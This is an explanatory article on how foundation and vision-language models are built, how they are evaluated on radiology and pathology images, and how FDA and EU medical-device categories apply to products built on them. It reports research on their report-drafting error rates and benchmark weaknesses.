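# Foundation models in radiology and pathology, and the device categories they strain

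## What counts as a medical device, and what a foundation model is

Medical imaging software takes in an X-ray, a CT scan or a digitised microscope slide and returns an alert, a mark on the picture, a measurement or a paragraph of text that a clinician can act on. In the United States and the European Union, software that a company sells for diagnosis is generally a medical device under the law, like a thermometer or a pacemaker, and device law sets how much its maker has to prove. Until recently, nearly every such program did one job. Companies now also build on foundation models. Developers train these models on broad collections of data, and they or other firms can then use them for many jobs.

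HealthPNX, an older kind of program from Zebra Medical Vision, checks chest X-rays for pneumothorax, a leak of air into the space around the lung that can make the lung collapse. When it finds signs of one, it sends a notice to the radiologist's workstation so the radiologist can open that X-ray sooner. The program outputs no image and does not point to any spot on the X-ray, according to the consultancy Innolitics, which worked from the maker's filing with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Zebra partly chose to make the product this narrow, since it had trained its algorithms on more than 40 common findings, according to *FDA clears Zebra's AI algorithm for pneumothorax*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Labels for such programs are also narrow. The form that the FDA published for qXR-PTX-PE, a similar program, limits it to adult chest X-rays and two predetermined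 findings, pneumothorax and fluid around the lung.

Now suppose a hospital sends the same X-ray to a model that drafts the whole report. The draft may cover the heart, the lungs, the ribs and the position of any tubes, and end with an overall impression. Keith Dreyer, chief science officer of the American College of Radiology's Data Science Institute, calls this "diagnostic draft reporting" in *Narrow vs Generative AI*, a set of slides for an FDA advisory committee. The model turns the image into text, and a radiologist corrects the draft and issues the final report. Anyone testing HealthPNX can collect X-rays with and without a collapsed lung and count the hits, misses and false alarms. A draft report has no such short list of right answers, because it can be wrong about anything in the image or describe something that isn't there.

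### Intended use

Device law starts from the purpose for which a manufacturer offers a product. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation or MDR, defines a medical device in Article 2 as any instrument, software or other article that its manufacturer intends for one of a list of medical purposes, including the diagnosis, monitoring, prediction and treatment of disease. It defines "intended purpose" as the use that the manufacturer gives on the label, in the instructions, in sales material and in the clinical evaluation. The American statute similarly defines a device as an article intended for use in the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease, but it excludes some software, such as programs for hospital administration. The American term for intended purpose is "intended use".

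The same code can be a device in one product and not in another, depending on what the manufacturer says it is for. *Software as Medical Device*, a guide to the MDR from the consultancy Johner Institute, gives the example of a program that records vital signs. If the manufacturer states that the recording is for documentation only, the program is not a medical device. If the manufacturer states that doctors can use the readings to spot trends and choose a drug, the same program is a medical device. The FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) gives the example of an app that switches on a small LED lamp. The app is not a device if it is sold to light up objects in general. If it is promoted to doctors as a lamp for examining patients, the FDA would consider its intended use similar to that of an ophthalmoscope, the instrument for looking into the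 eye.

The FDA also writes that its oversight follows a program's function rather than its platform, so software that interprets heart tracings is a device on a phone just as it is on a desktop computer. This is consistent with Johner's advice that purpose counts for more than function, because "function" here means the medical job for which the maker offers the software.

The two systems differ, however, in what counts as evidence of intent. The European definition points to documents that the manufacturer writes. The American rule, *Meaning of intended uses* (2021) in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, is based on "objective intent". Evidence of this can include labels, advertising, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution, such as people using it, with the firm's knowledge, for something the firm never advertised. If a device already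 has authorisation or an exemption, the firm's knowledge that doctors use it for an unapproved purpose is not enough, by itself, to show that the firm intends that use.

That limit matters for general models. A company that sells a chatbot to the public, knowing that people upload scans to it, holds no device authorisation, so the wording of the rule does not clearly protect it. Dreyer labels consumer use of such models "no claims, no regs". This slightly overstates the American rule, because the FDA can consider evidence other than claims, though claims remain the usual evidence. Under the same rule, a seller who intends a product for uses its supplier did not intend must provide labelling for those uses. A company that sells someone else's general model for reading chest X-rays is in roughly this position.

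### What a risk class does

A device's risk class determines how strictly it is regulated. The FDA has three classes. Class I devices mostly reach the market without prior review. For devices of low to moderate risk, the maker usually files a 510(k), arguing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, or a De Novo request if no equivalent exists. High-risk devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route. The FDA also does not enforce its requirements for some low-risk software that meets the definition of a device. In the EU, the MDR has classes I, IIa, IIb and III. A device's class depends on its intended purpose and inherent risks, according to *Intended purpose and classification*, a page by Fimea, the Finnish medicines and devices regulator.

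The manufacturer's stated purpose brings a product under device law and largely determines its class. A manufacturer that narrows its claim from "diagnoses" to "notifies" can change the evidence it must provide without changing the software.

### The models

HealthPNX is a task-specific classifier, a model trained to give one fixed kind of output, either "suspected pneumothorax" or nothing. The term "foundation model" comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a Stanford University report by Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021). They defined it as a model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. Training generally relies on self-supervision, in which the model learns from tasks built from the data, such as predicting a missing word in a sentence, so nobody has to label examples by hand. They chose "foundation" because such a model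 is incomplete and serves as a common base on which others build, and they rejected "general-purpose model" because it doesn't convey that incompleteness. The EU's legislators later used nearly the same phrase, "general-purpose AI model", for a legal category in the AI Act.

The definition of a foundation model is imprecise. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper on how governments might regulate the most capable models, considered "broad data" and "wide range of tasks" as legal tests and concluded that both may be too vague. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, still uses similar criteria: broad data, self-supervision and adaptability. Some cases are clear. A large crawl of web text is broad and a set of weather data is not, and a language model has a much wider range of uses than a model that only generates music. Medicine has many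 borderline cases. A model trained only on a million chest X-rays might support dozens of lung products but be useless for knees. Its range is broad compared with HealthPNX and narrow compared with a commercial chatbot.

A vision-language model (VLM) is a foundation model that handles both images and text, such as the report-drafting model above. Many foundation models in medicine are not VLMs. Virchow, a vision-only model from the pathology company Paige, was trained on more than 1.5 million slide images, according to Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (2026) ("SaMD" stands for software as a medical device). Developers can build classifiers on top of it.

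The two main ways to adapt a foundation model are fine-tuning and prompting. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, more specific set of data, which changes its internal numbers. Prompting gives the model an instruction in words and leaves those numbers unchanged. This complicates device law, because a user who can write the prompt can change what the product does. Dreyer would therefore treat a generative product as low risk only if its instruction is fixed, among other conditions.

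### Base model, adapted model, labelled product

A product built this way has layers, and it is hard to regulate in large part because different people may be responsible for each one.

The base model is the foundation model before anyone fits it to a medical task. The adapted model is the base model after a developer has fine-tuned it or added fixed instructions and limits. The labelled product is the adapted model together with its interface, its instructions for use and its maker's statement of what it is for. Aidoc, a radiology software company, makes all three. Its base model is called CARE1, and in December 2024 the FDA cleared a tool built on it that flags suspected rib fractures. Aidoc's later tools flag up to 11 conditions. In other cases these layers belong to separate firms. HOPPR, for instance, offers its foundation model as a platform on which other device companies can fine-tune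 their own tools.

In *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a background document for the FDA's advisers, agency staff wrote that foundation models generally have no intended use as a device, but that a product built on one may be a device if its own intended use fits the definition. They gave the example of one base model used in two products, one that identifies tumour tissue in a biopsy image and another that chats about the image and the pathology report. The FDA had already taken a similar position on smartphones. Under its software policy, a phone maker does not become a device maker just because a heart-monitoring app runs on its phone, so long as it does not market the phone for medical functions.

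The analogy is limited because a base model supplies much of the interpretation, whereas a phone contributes a screen and a processor and the app's author writes the part that interprets the heartbeat. Bommasani and colleagues stressed that defects in a foundation model pass to every model adapted from it, so a blind spot in one base model could turn up in several companies' products that each passed review separately. The company that sells the labelled product may be badly placed to find the blind spot. According to the FDA document, such a company may struggle to learn how the base model works or what data went into it, yet it remains responsible for the device's safety. The agency is still considering the problem, and in August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that it says is neither guidance nor a change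 of policy. One idea in the paper is a separate file on a model, and Applied Clinical Trials (2026), a trade publication, reports that submitting one would not authorise the model for any device use.

### What a rule can attach to

A lawmaker who wants to regulate the report-drafting model can attach a rule to the technology, the use, or the maker's claim. A rule on the technology gives the developer duties because the model has certain training or abilities, whatever anyone does with it. A rule on use binds whoever reads X-rays with the model, whatever the maker wrote on the label. A rule on the claim binds the company that offers the model for reading X-rays. The choice hardly matters for HealthPNX, because the program can do only what its maker claims for it. It matters for a general model, because people can use it for things its maker doesn't claim, as when a doctor pastes a scan into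 an ordinary chatbot.

Three regimes matter here:

- The FDA regulates devices under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and works mainly from intended use.
- The EU's device regulations, the MDR and its sister regulation for in vitro diagnostics (the IVDR, for tests on specimens taken from the body), work from the manufacturer's stated purpose.
- The EU AI Act does something different from both, because it places duties on general-purpose AI models as such, and separately on "high-risk" AI systems, a category that takes in most AI medical devices.

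The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. An amendment in July 2026 delayed its duties for high-risk AI in medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026).

Device categories in the United States and Europe therefore depend chiefly on what the manufacturer claims the product is for. Technology also matters. To clear a product by the 510(k) route, the FDA compares both its intended use and its technology with those of an older device, and the FDA warned in its 2024 document that a generative product would probably raise different questions of safety from a conventional one with the same intended use. But both that comparison and the decision about whether the product is a device at all start from the manufacturer's claim.

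This works as long as the claim is a good guide to what the software will do. The FDA gives an example where it may not be, a program that summarises a patient's conversation with a clinician. If the model makes something up, the summary may contain a diagnosis that nobody mentioned. The documentation tool has then produced a medical opinion, although the maker's claim has not changed. The agency's staff wrote that this kind of uncertainty makes it hard to define the limits of a device's intended use, and that unclear limits make the device hard to classify.

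A model that stays accurate can also be hard to regulate because it does many things well. According to Dreyer's slides, radiology has 3,581 potential findings across organ systems and types of scan, and American diagnostic software covers about 1 per cent of them. One base model might cover much of the remainder, and might also sort the reading queue, mark the image and draft the report, jobs that fall under separate FDA categories. Its maker can bring it to market one narrow claim at a time, leaving most of its abilities unreviewed, or claim everything at once, which would require someone to work out how to test it.

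## How image-and-text models work and how well they read scans and slides

One base model can support both a triage alert and a drafted report because both products start by turning an image into numbers. The model's image encoder turns a chest X-ray into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that other software can use. A good encoder returns similar vectors for X-rays that show the same disease, even if the patients differ in build and the hospitals use different machines. Developers can train an encoder on images alone, often by having it match two altered crops of the same picture, or on images paired with the reports radiologists have already written about them.

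### Training on pairs of images and reports

Contrastive training uses those reports, so nobody has to label diseases by hand. An image encoder turns each X-ray into a vector, and a text encoder turns each report into a vector of the same length. The similarity of the two vectors is a number between −1 and 1. Training adjusts both encoders so that each X-ray has a high similarity to its own report and a low similarity to the other reports in the same batch. OpenAI's CLIP (2021) made this method standard for ordinary photographs and captions.

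For a batch of $N$ pairs, let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity between image $i$ and report $j$. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right report when it has to match an image to one of the $N$ reports. The second is the probability it gives to the right image when it starts from a report. The "temperature" $\tau$ controls how sharply the model separates close candidates. Suppose a batch has three pairs, with these similarities:

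| | Report A: collapsed lung | Report B: fluid around the lung | Report C: normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| X-ray B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| X-ray C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Dividing by $\tau$ = 0.1 turns X-ray A's similarities into 6, 4 and 1. The probability for its own report is 403/(403 + 55 + 3), or 0.88, which adds 0.13 to the loss (the negative logarithm of 0.88). For X-ray B, the model gives the collapsed-lung report and the correct report the same probability, 0.49, which adds 0.72. X-ray C adds 0.07. The average over the three images is 0.31. The same calculation starting from the reports gives 0.24, and the loss for the batch is the average of the two, about 0.27. If every pair were equally similar, the loss would be 1.10. If training lowers the similarity between X-ray B and the collapsed-lung report from 0.5 to 0.2, the loss falls to 0.12.

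The method is weaker in medicine because its formula counts every other report in the batch as wrong, although two healthy patients may have nearly identical reports. The encoder can also reach a low loss by learning easy differences while remaining poor at fine ones. Harrison.ai, an Australian radiology company, therefore adds wrong descriptions that read like the right one but differ clinically, and makes them harder as training goes on (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*). It used about 6 million image-report instances. Merlin, a Stanford model from 2024, was trained with the method on 15,331 whole abdominal CT scans with their reports and diagnosis codes.

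A contrastive model can do some diagnosis without being trained for the particular finding. For example, a user gives it an X-ray and two phrases, "collapsed lung" and "no collapsed lung", and takes whichever phrase the model scores as closer to the image. The user can change the task by changing the phrases.

### From an image to a written report

Contrastive models match text to images but don't write any. A generative VLM adds a language model, and works in four steps:

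1. The image encoder returns a set of vectors, roughly one for each small patch of the image.
2. A connector, a small network, converts these into vectors of the kind the language model uses for words.
3. The language model receives them along with an instruction, such as "describe the findings".
4. It computes a probability for every possible next word, adds one word to the text, and repeats until the report is complete.

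During training, developers compare these probabilities with the words the radiologist wrote. If the model gives "effusion" a probability of 0.6 after "small left pleural", that word adds 0.51 to the loss, and at a probability of 0.05 it would add 3.0.

Neuro-VL, a University of Michigan model for brain scans, connects an image encoder to an open language model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Zhao, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes training it on nearly 1 million MRI and CT studies from about 450,000 patients, then fine-tuning the combined model on 740,000 questions and answers that GPT-5 models wrote from radiologists' reports. Microsoft's MAIRA-2 (2024), which writes chest X-ray reports, had about 510,000 training pairs. Google's MedGemma (2025) covers several kinds of medical image and has open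 weights, so anyone can download and adapt it.

Radiologists often write "unchanged since the previous study" in their reports. A model trained on those reports learns the phrase and can produce it for a patient who has no previous study.

### Pathology slides

A digitised microscope slide is far too large for an encoder to process in one piece. A scan of 50,000 by 40,000 pixels has 2 billion pixels, enough for 32,000 tiles of 250 by 250 pixels. Software cuts the scan into tiles, discards the blank ones and encodes each of the rest as a separate vector. Pooling then combines these thousands of vectors into one for the whole slide.

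The simplest way to pool is to average, but averaging can hide a small tumour. If 40 of the 32,000 tiles contain cancer, they get about 0.1 per cent of the weight. Attention pooling uses a weighted average, in which a small network scores each tile and higher-scoring tiles count for more. If the cancer tiles score 6 and the others 0, the same softmax calculation as above gives the 40 tiles about a third of the weight. Developers can train this step with only a diagnosis for the whole slide, so no pathologist has to outline the tumour.

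Some pathology models process only individual tiles, while others also include the pooling step. *Ensemble learning of pathology foundation models for precision oncology* (2025) puts UNI, CONCH v1.5 and Virchow2 in the first group and Prov-GigaPath and TITAN in the second. Several of the training-set sizes below come from *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (2026).

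| Model | Encodes | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| UNI | Tiles | 100 million tiles from 100,000 slides |
| UNI2-h | Tiles | Over 200 million tiles from over 350,000 slides |
| CONCH | Tiles, with text | 1.17 million image-caption pairs |
| Virchow | Tiles | 1.5 million slides |
| Virchow2 | Tiles | 1.7 billion tiles from 3.1 million slides |
| Prov-GigaPath | Tiles, then slides | 1.3 billion tiles from 171,189 slides |
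| TITAN | Slides, with text | 335,645 slides |

Summarising an image tile in one vector loses detail. *CellPath-Bench* (2026) tests how well pathology encoders represent single cells. Virchow2 scored about 35 with vectors taken at the cell nucleus and about 16 with the single vector that summarises the tile. A product that counts dividing cells may therefore need a different encoder output than a product that identifies the tumour type.

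### One encoder, several products

Virchow2's encoder has about 632 million parameters and describes a tile in 1,280 numbers. A developer can turn these into a yes-or-no answer by multiplying each number by a weight, adding up the results and setting a cut-off. The weights and cut-off make up the "head", whose 1,281 adjustable numbers the developer can fit without changing the encoder.

In a triage product, the software sends an alert when the sum exceeds the cut-off. For a lesion marker, the developer applies a similar sum to each patch or tile and colours the places with high scores. For a prognosis score, the developer fits the weights to records of how long patients lived or whether the cancer came back, and drops the cut-off. To draft a report, the developer attaches a small connector and a language model, which usually comes ready-made and may be larger than the encoder.

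Small heads on a frozen image encoder can outperform VLMs at detecting specific findings. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, froze RAD-DINO, a chest X-ray encoder, and fitted one simple head per finding. On 1,852 questions about whether a finding was present, this setup reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positive and negative cases) of 68.5 per cent, higher than all five VLMs they tested. The heads had the advantage of being trained on exactly those findings, and a VLM can also answer questions for which nobody has fitted a head.

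A regulator can learn little about a lesion-marking head from test results for a triage head on the same encoder, because each has its own weights and cut-off. But both are affected by the encoder's faults. If the encoder gives almost the same vector for a normal lung and one with a very small air leak, no head can reliably tell them apart.

### Error rates in drafted chest X-ray reports

Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, had five VLMs write chest X-ray reports for 478 emergency patients in Seoul who also had a CT scan the same day. Three chest radiologists graded these reports and the original radiologists' reports without knowing which were which. They counted clinically significant errors they considered unacceptable, and judged whether each report was usable as written or after minor edits. A report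 counted as containing a hallucination if it included something a single frontal X-ray can't show, such as a measurement or a comparison with an older scan.

| Author of the report | Serious misses (%) | Acceptable (%) | Hallucinations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRead | 5.3 | 84.5 | 0.3 |
| Radiologists | 13.9 | 74.3 | 0.1 |
| MedGemma | 16.8 | 71.4 | 5.4 |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5 | 65.6 | 17.4 |
| MedVersa | 25.9 | 63.7 | 12.3 |
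| Lingshu | 43.0 | 41.1 | 11.0 |

AIRead's result is impressive, but there are reasons to discount it somewhat. The study's two senior authors are affiliated with Soombit.ai, which makes AIRead. The human reports came from residents and later from board-certified radiologists covering extra shifts during a national strike. The blinding was probably weak because the median report was 5 words long for radiologists and 275 for MedGemma.

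The researchers used the four open models without adjusting them to the hospital, so these models' results give a fair idea of how a model performs when someone downloads it and uses it as is. The models did worst on rare findings. None of the five found any of the 10 cases of miliary nodules (tiny spots scattered through both lungs, which can be a sign of tuberculosis), although X-rays can miss these too. Lingshu missed all nine collapsed lungs.

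In other studies, the models performed nearer to radiologists or slightly worse than them. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, includes a large study in which readers accepted 70.5 per cent of AI chest X-ray reports and 73.3 per cent of radiologists' reports. Mall and colleagues cite an evaluation in which participants rated 65.4 per cent of Harrison.ai's earlier drafts acceptable, against 79.6 per cent for radiologists.

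Hallucination rates are hard to compare because researchers count different things. Mall and colleagues also cite a reader study that found rates of 5.7 per cent for Harrison.ai's earlier model, 10.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 and 19.3 per cent for MAIRA-2, the last of which is close to Lim's figure. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* reports 74.4 per cent across 2,520 assessments of older general chatbots, mostly because they described abnormalities that were not in the image. Lim's team would have counted an invented pneumonia as a diagnostic error, not a hallucination. A maker that quotes a low rate should therefore state its definition.

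Automated scores take less work than human grading but are weaker evidence. RadGraph F1, a common metric, measures how much the findings in a generated report overlap with those in the radiologist's. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) gives 29.5 per cent for a MedGemma model and 34.6 for MAIRA-2, with a warning that the test sets may differ. But in Lim's study, which used human graders, MedGemma made fewer serious misses than MAIRA-2.

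### General models, specialised models and human readers

General models have improved quickly on hard cases. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), a test of 50 difficult cases from several kinds of imaging, board-certified radiologists got 83 per cent right, trainees 45 per cent, and GPT-5, the best model at the time, 30 per cent. Two months later Gemini 3 Pro got 51 per cent, according to *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) by CRASH Lab, the group at Ashoka University in India that runs the test.

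The second version has 200 cases and also scores confidence. A confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758 (The Decoder, *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*). On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists. Much of the remaining gap therefore comes from models answering when they should say "I don't know", which matters a great deal for software that might work with little supervision. Open-weight and medical models did worse because they tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence.

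Specialised models do better than general ones in their own field. Zhao's team compared Neuro-VL with GPT-5.4 on 31,975 closed questions about brain scans, drawn from their own hospital and from 24 public datasets covering 21 countries. Neuro-VL scored higher on 16 of 17 combinations of task and dataset group, by an average of 15.9 percentage points. On children's scans it scored 89.2 per cent, compared with 61.8 per cent for GPT-5.4. These are good results for a model with an 8-billion-parameter language component, and most of the datasets came from outside the developers' hospital. But the developers built the test, and another language model judged the full reports. An average lead over GPT-5.4 also doesn't show that Neuro-VL would be consistently accurate at each new hospital, which is what a buyer needs.

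In pathology the answers are less stable. *CaseScope* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 open and four proprietary models on 436 teaching cases, each with several images from one lesion and ten possible diagnoses. Each model answered every case ten times, with the options in a different order each time. The best proprietary model was right 78.3 per cent of the time on a single pass, but in all ten orders on only 61.7 per cent of cases. The best open model fell from 50.6 per cent to 17.9 per cent on the same measures. Wrong answers tended to be the classic look-alike that textbooks warn students about.

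Experts had already picked the important fields in those cases, so the models did not have to find a few abnormal cells on a whole slide. For diseases that appeared in both the teaching cases and published atlases, the proprietary models scored 13 points lower on the atlas images.

### Answers without the image

A model can score well on an imaging test without using the images. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on visual questions with the pictures removed. On average, the models confidently described the missing picture more than 60 per cent of the time. With the kind of instructions that evaluators normally use, most models did so 90 to 100 per cent of the time. When asked repeatedly about medical images that didn't exist, Gemini 3 Pro returned a disease more often than a normal result, and its diagnoses included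 melanoma and heart attack. If a scan fails to upload, the user may therefore get a diagnosis instead of an error message.

The same team tested four frontier models on six benchmarks, three of them medical, with and without images. Without images, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy on average. The team then trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions it beat the frontier models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. It had learned patterns in how the benchmark's questions and answers were written. Outperforming radiologists on such a benchmark is therefore little evidence that a model can read images, unless someone has also tested it with the images removed.

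Careful selection of questions doesn't fully stop models from answering correctly without the picture. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) describes a test with 175 questions that clinicians agreed required the picture. Models still scored well above the 20 per cent expected from chance without it.

Lotfinia and colleagues used a stricter method. They kept each question the same but swapped in another patient's X-ray with the opposite finding, so the originally correct answer became wrong. Of the five VLMs, LLaVA-Med answered yes every time. Mistral Small changed some answers, but about as often when the new X-ray had the same finding as when it had the opposite one. The other three did use the X-ray, but after the swap they still gave about half of their originally correct answers, which were now wrong. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86 and 82 per cent,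 and the models scored between 50 and 73. The models were open-weight and some were small, so their scores don't apply to the best commercial models. The same method would work on those models and needs only a second set of X-rays with known findings.

### Why open-ended output resists testing

A few hundred X-rays are enough to estimate how often a single-finding program such as HealthPNX is wrong. Drafted reports can vary much more. Lim's team checked them for 15 findings, which can be present or absent in 32,768 combinations, not counting differences in location, size, severity or wording.

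A more practical problem is that testing a model on rare findings takes many patients. If a model misses none of 60 positive cases, a standard statistical rule gives 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than about 5 per cent of such cases. Lim's 478 patients included one with free air in the abdomen, an emergency that can mean a perforated bowel. If that rate is typical, a hospital would need about 29,000 patients like Lim's to collect 60 cases. Testing all 3,581 findings on Dreyer's list this way would take more than 200,000 positive examples, and the model would have to detect every one.

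Results also vary with the wording of the user's prompt. Zhao's team gave models 320 brain scans that radiologists had reported as normal. With a neutral question, GPT-5.4 avoided inventing a serious abnormality 87.7 per cent of the time. This fell to 64.1 per cent when the question assumed there was one, and to 51.4 per cent when it also named a location. Neuro-VL, whose training included corrected false premises, stayed above 95 per cent throughout. On scans with a known tumour or stroke, replacing the right diagnosis in the prompt with a wrong one cut GPT-5.4's success from 99.6 to 44.5 per cent and Neuro-VL's from 95.1 to 90.2. Training can evidently reduce the effect. But if the prompts had always named the right diagnosis, GPT-5.4 would have scored slightly above Neuro-VL on these scans, and the test would not have measured how each model performs when a doctor suggests a wrong one.

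A maker can remove this variation by fixing the prompt. The output remains open-ended unless the maker also restricts what the model can write, for example to a fixed list of findings with a tested error rate for each. Each restriction makes the product easier to test and brings it closer to the narrow software that the device categories were written for.

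## How the FDA sorts imaging software into categories

The FDA has written its categories into federal regulations one at a time, often after a company submitted software that fit no existing category. Each regulation covers a "generic type of device". Under the definition reprinted in FindLaw's *Definitions*, devices of one type broadly share their purpose, function, design, materials, energy source and any other features that affect safety and effectiveness, and similar controls are enough for all of them. Software has no materials or energy source to compare, so on paper the comparison rests on purpose, design and function.

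All the imaging types described here are in class II. Makers of class II devices follow the general rules for every device and the "special controls" that the FDA sets for each type (FDA, 2025). For image-reading software, the special controls are mostly instructions about what to test and what to put on the label.

### The substantial-equivalence test

The older device with which a 510(k) compares the new one is called the predicate. FDA's *The 510(k) Program*, a guidance from 2014, includes a flowchart of the decision. Reviewers ask these questions in order:

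1. Does the new device have the same intended use as the predicate? If it doesn't, it is not equivalent.
2. Does it have the same technological characteristics? If so, it is equivalent.
3. If the technology differs, do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? If they do, it is not equivalent.
4. If they don't, do the maker's data show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate?

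According to FDA guidance, reviewers rely on the company's proposed labelling, so the company's wording largely decides a device's intended use. A device found equivalent to a predicate takes on the predicate's class and requirements. The agency explained in its 1986 memo, *Premarket Notification Review Program*, that the two devices don't have to be identical.

The third question matters most for foundation models. Suppose a company replaces the older neural network in its collapsed-lung alert with a head on a foundation model's encoder. Reviewers still need to know how often the alert misses a collapsed lung and how often it goes off when there isn't one, and test data can measure both. If the new version also writes a paragraph about the X-ray, reviewers have to ask whether the paragraph describes things that aren't there, which they never had to ask about an alert.

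When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it creates a new device type, and later companies can use the first product as their predicate. The agency granted one company's request for triage software on 13 February 2018 and then added the type to the regulations (FDA, 2020). Some detection software instead started in class III, the high-risk class, and the FDA moved it to class II in January 2020 (Ridley, *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software*). Of the 1,430 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 1995 to 2025, 1,376 came through 510(k), the route that relies on a predicate (AuntMinnie, *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*).

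### The radiology types and their evidence

The main radiology types are all in Part 892 of Title 21 of the federal code.

| Regulation | Type | What the software does | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 892.2050 | Image management and processing | Displays, enhances, outlines and measures, for a trained practitioner to interpret | Conformity with standards for image files and displays |
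| 892.2060 | Diagnosis (CADx) | Characterises a lesion as suspicious for cancer | Better reading with the software; accuracy of the software alone |
| 892.2070 | Detection (CADe) | Marks places that may be abnormal | Better reading with the software; accuracy of the software alone |
| 892.2080 | Triage (CADt) | Notifies clinicians that an urgent image is waiting | Effective triage, such as a shorter time to review; accuracy of the software alone |
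| 892.2090 | Detection plus diagnosis (CADe/x) | Finds, locates and characterises fractures, lesions or other disease-specific findings | Accuracy of the software alone, including location; better reading by its intended users |

The definitions in the eCFR also limit what each type may do. Triage software may not mark a spot on the image or remove a case from the reading queue, and ordinary practice remains the default for every patient. Detection software is not for triage or for recommending a diagnosis. Software for diagnosis alone covers only lesions that might be cancer. RevealAI-Lung, for example, scores lung nodules already found on CT scans to help clinicians judge the risk of cancer. The FDA cleared it in January 2026 after 234 days, according to Innolitics' *RevealAI-Lung* (2026).

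To show that software helps radiologists read images more accurately, makers usually run a reader study. A group of radiologists reads the same images with and without the software, often some weeks apart so that they forget the cases, and the maker compares their accuracy. Fifteen radiologists reading 240 images both ways would produce 7,200 readings, so these studies are expensive. But a test of the software alone can't show whether it improves radiologists' work, because they may ignore a correct mark or believe a wrong one. The FDA relied on reader studies when it proposed moving detection software to class II. It thought makers could reduce the risk of false results by showing that readers do better with the software, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA moves to reclassify CAD software to class II*.

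The rule for detection software lets the maker use standalone tests, side-by-side comparisons or a reader study "as applicable", but the results must show that the software improves reading. The rule for software that both detects and diagnoses is stricter. It requires separate results for the software alone and for the people using it, and those people must match the intended users in training, certification and years of experience.

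### One pneumothorax model, three submissions

A hypothetical model scores each patch of a chest X-ray for signs of a collapsed lung and compares the highest score with a cut-off of 0.7. For one patient, a patch at the top of the right lung scores 0.91. The model's developer could sell it as three different products without changing the weights or cut-off.

In a triage product, the score triggers a message that an X-ray with a suspected pneumothorax is waiting. The radiologist doesn't see the score or the patch. The company files under § 892.2080 and tests the software's accuracy and speed. Aidoc's BriefCase is a real product of this kind. According to *From X-Rays to AI*, a handbook from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, it sent its notification in 13.1 seconds and was right on 94.2 per cent of 139 X-rays with a pneumothorax and 90.8 per cent of 480 without one, which works out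 at 8 misses and 44 false alerts.

A smaller share of alerts would be right in a hospital, where a collapsed lung is much rarer than in the test set. If 1 in 100 X-rays showed one, then among 10,000 X-rays BriefCase would flag about 94 of the 100 real cases and about 910 X-rays without one, so only about 1 alert in 11 would be right. This can be tolerable in triage, because a false alert changes the order in which X-rays are read and a missed case keeps its normal place in the queue.

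In a detection product, the radiologist sees an outline around the top of the right lung while reading the X-ray. A wrong outline could now cause a false diagnosis, and a missing one could falsely reassure the radiologist. The company files under § 892.2070 and has to show that radiologists read better with the outlines. It can't use its own triage product as the predicate, because the intended use has changed, so the submission would fail at the first question. The category is also an awkward fit, because software that outlines only collapsed lungs comes close to recommending a diagnosis, which detection software is not supposed to do.

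In the third product, the outline carries the label "pneumothorax" and the score of 0.91. The company files under § 892.2090. It has to test whether the outlines are in the right place, measure the accuracy of the software alone, and show that its intended users do better with the software. If it plans to sell to emergency doctors, it has to include them in the study. The company can't file under § 892.2060 for diagnosis software, because a collapsed lung is not a lesion suspicious for cancer.

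### The pathology types

The FDA treats software that reads microscope slides as an in vitro diagnostic, a test on a specimen from the body, because it regards the digital slide as a representation of the tissue. A different office reviews this software and has its own conventions about evidence, as Innolitics' *AI/ML in Digital Pathology and the Software-as-an-IVD Paradigm* (2026) explains.

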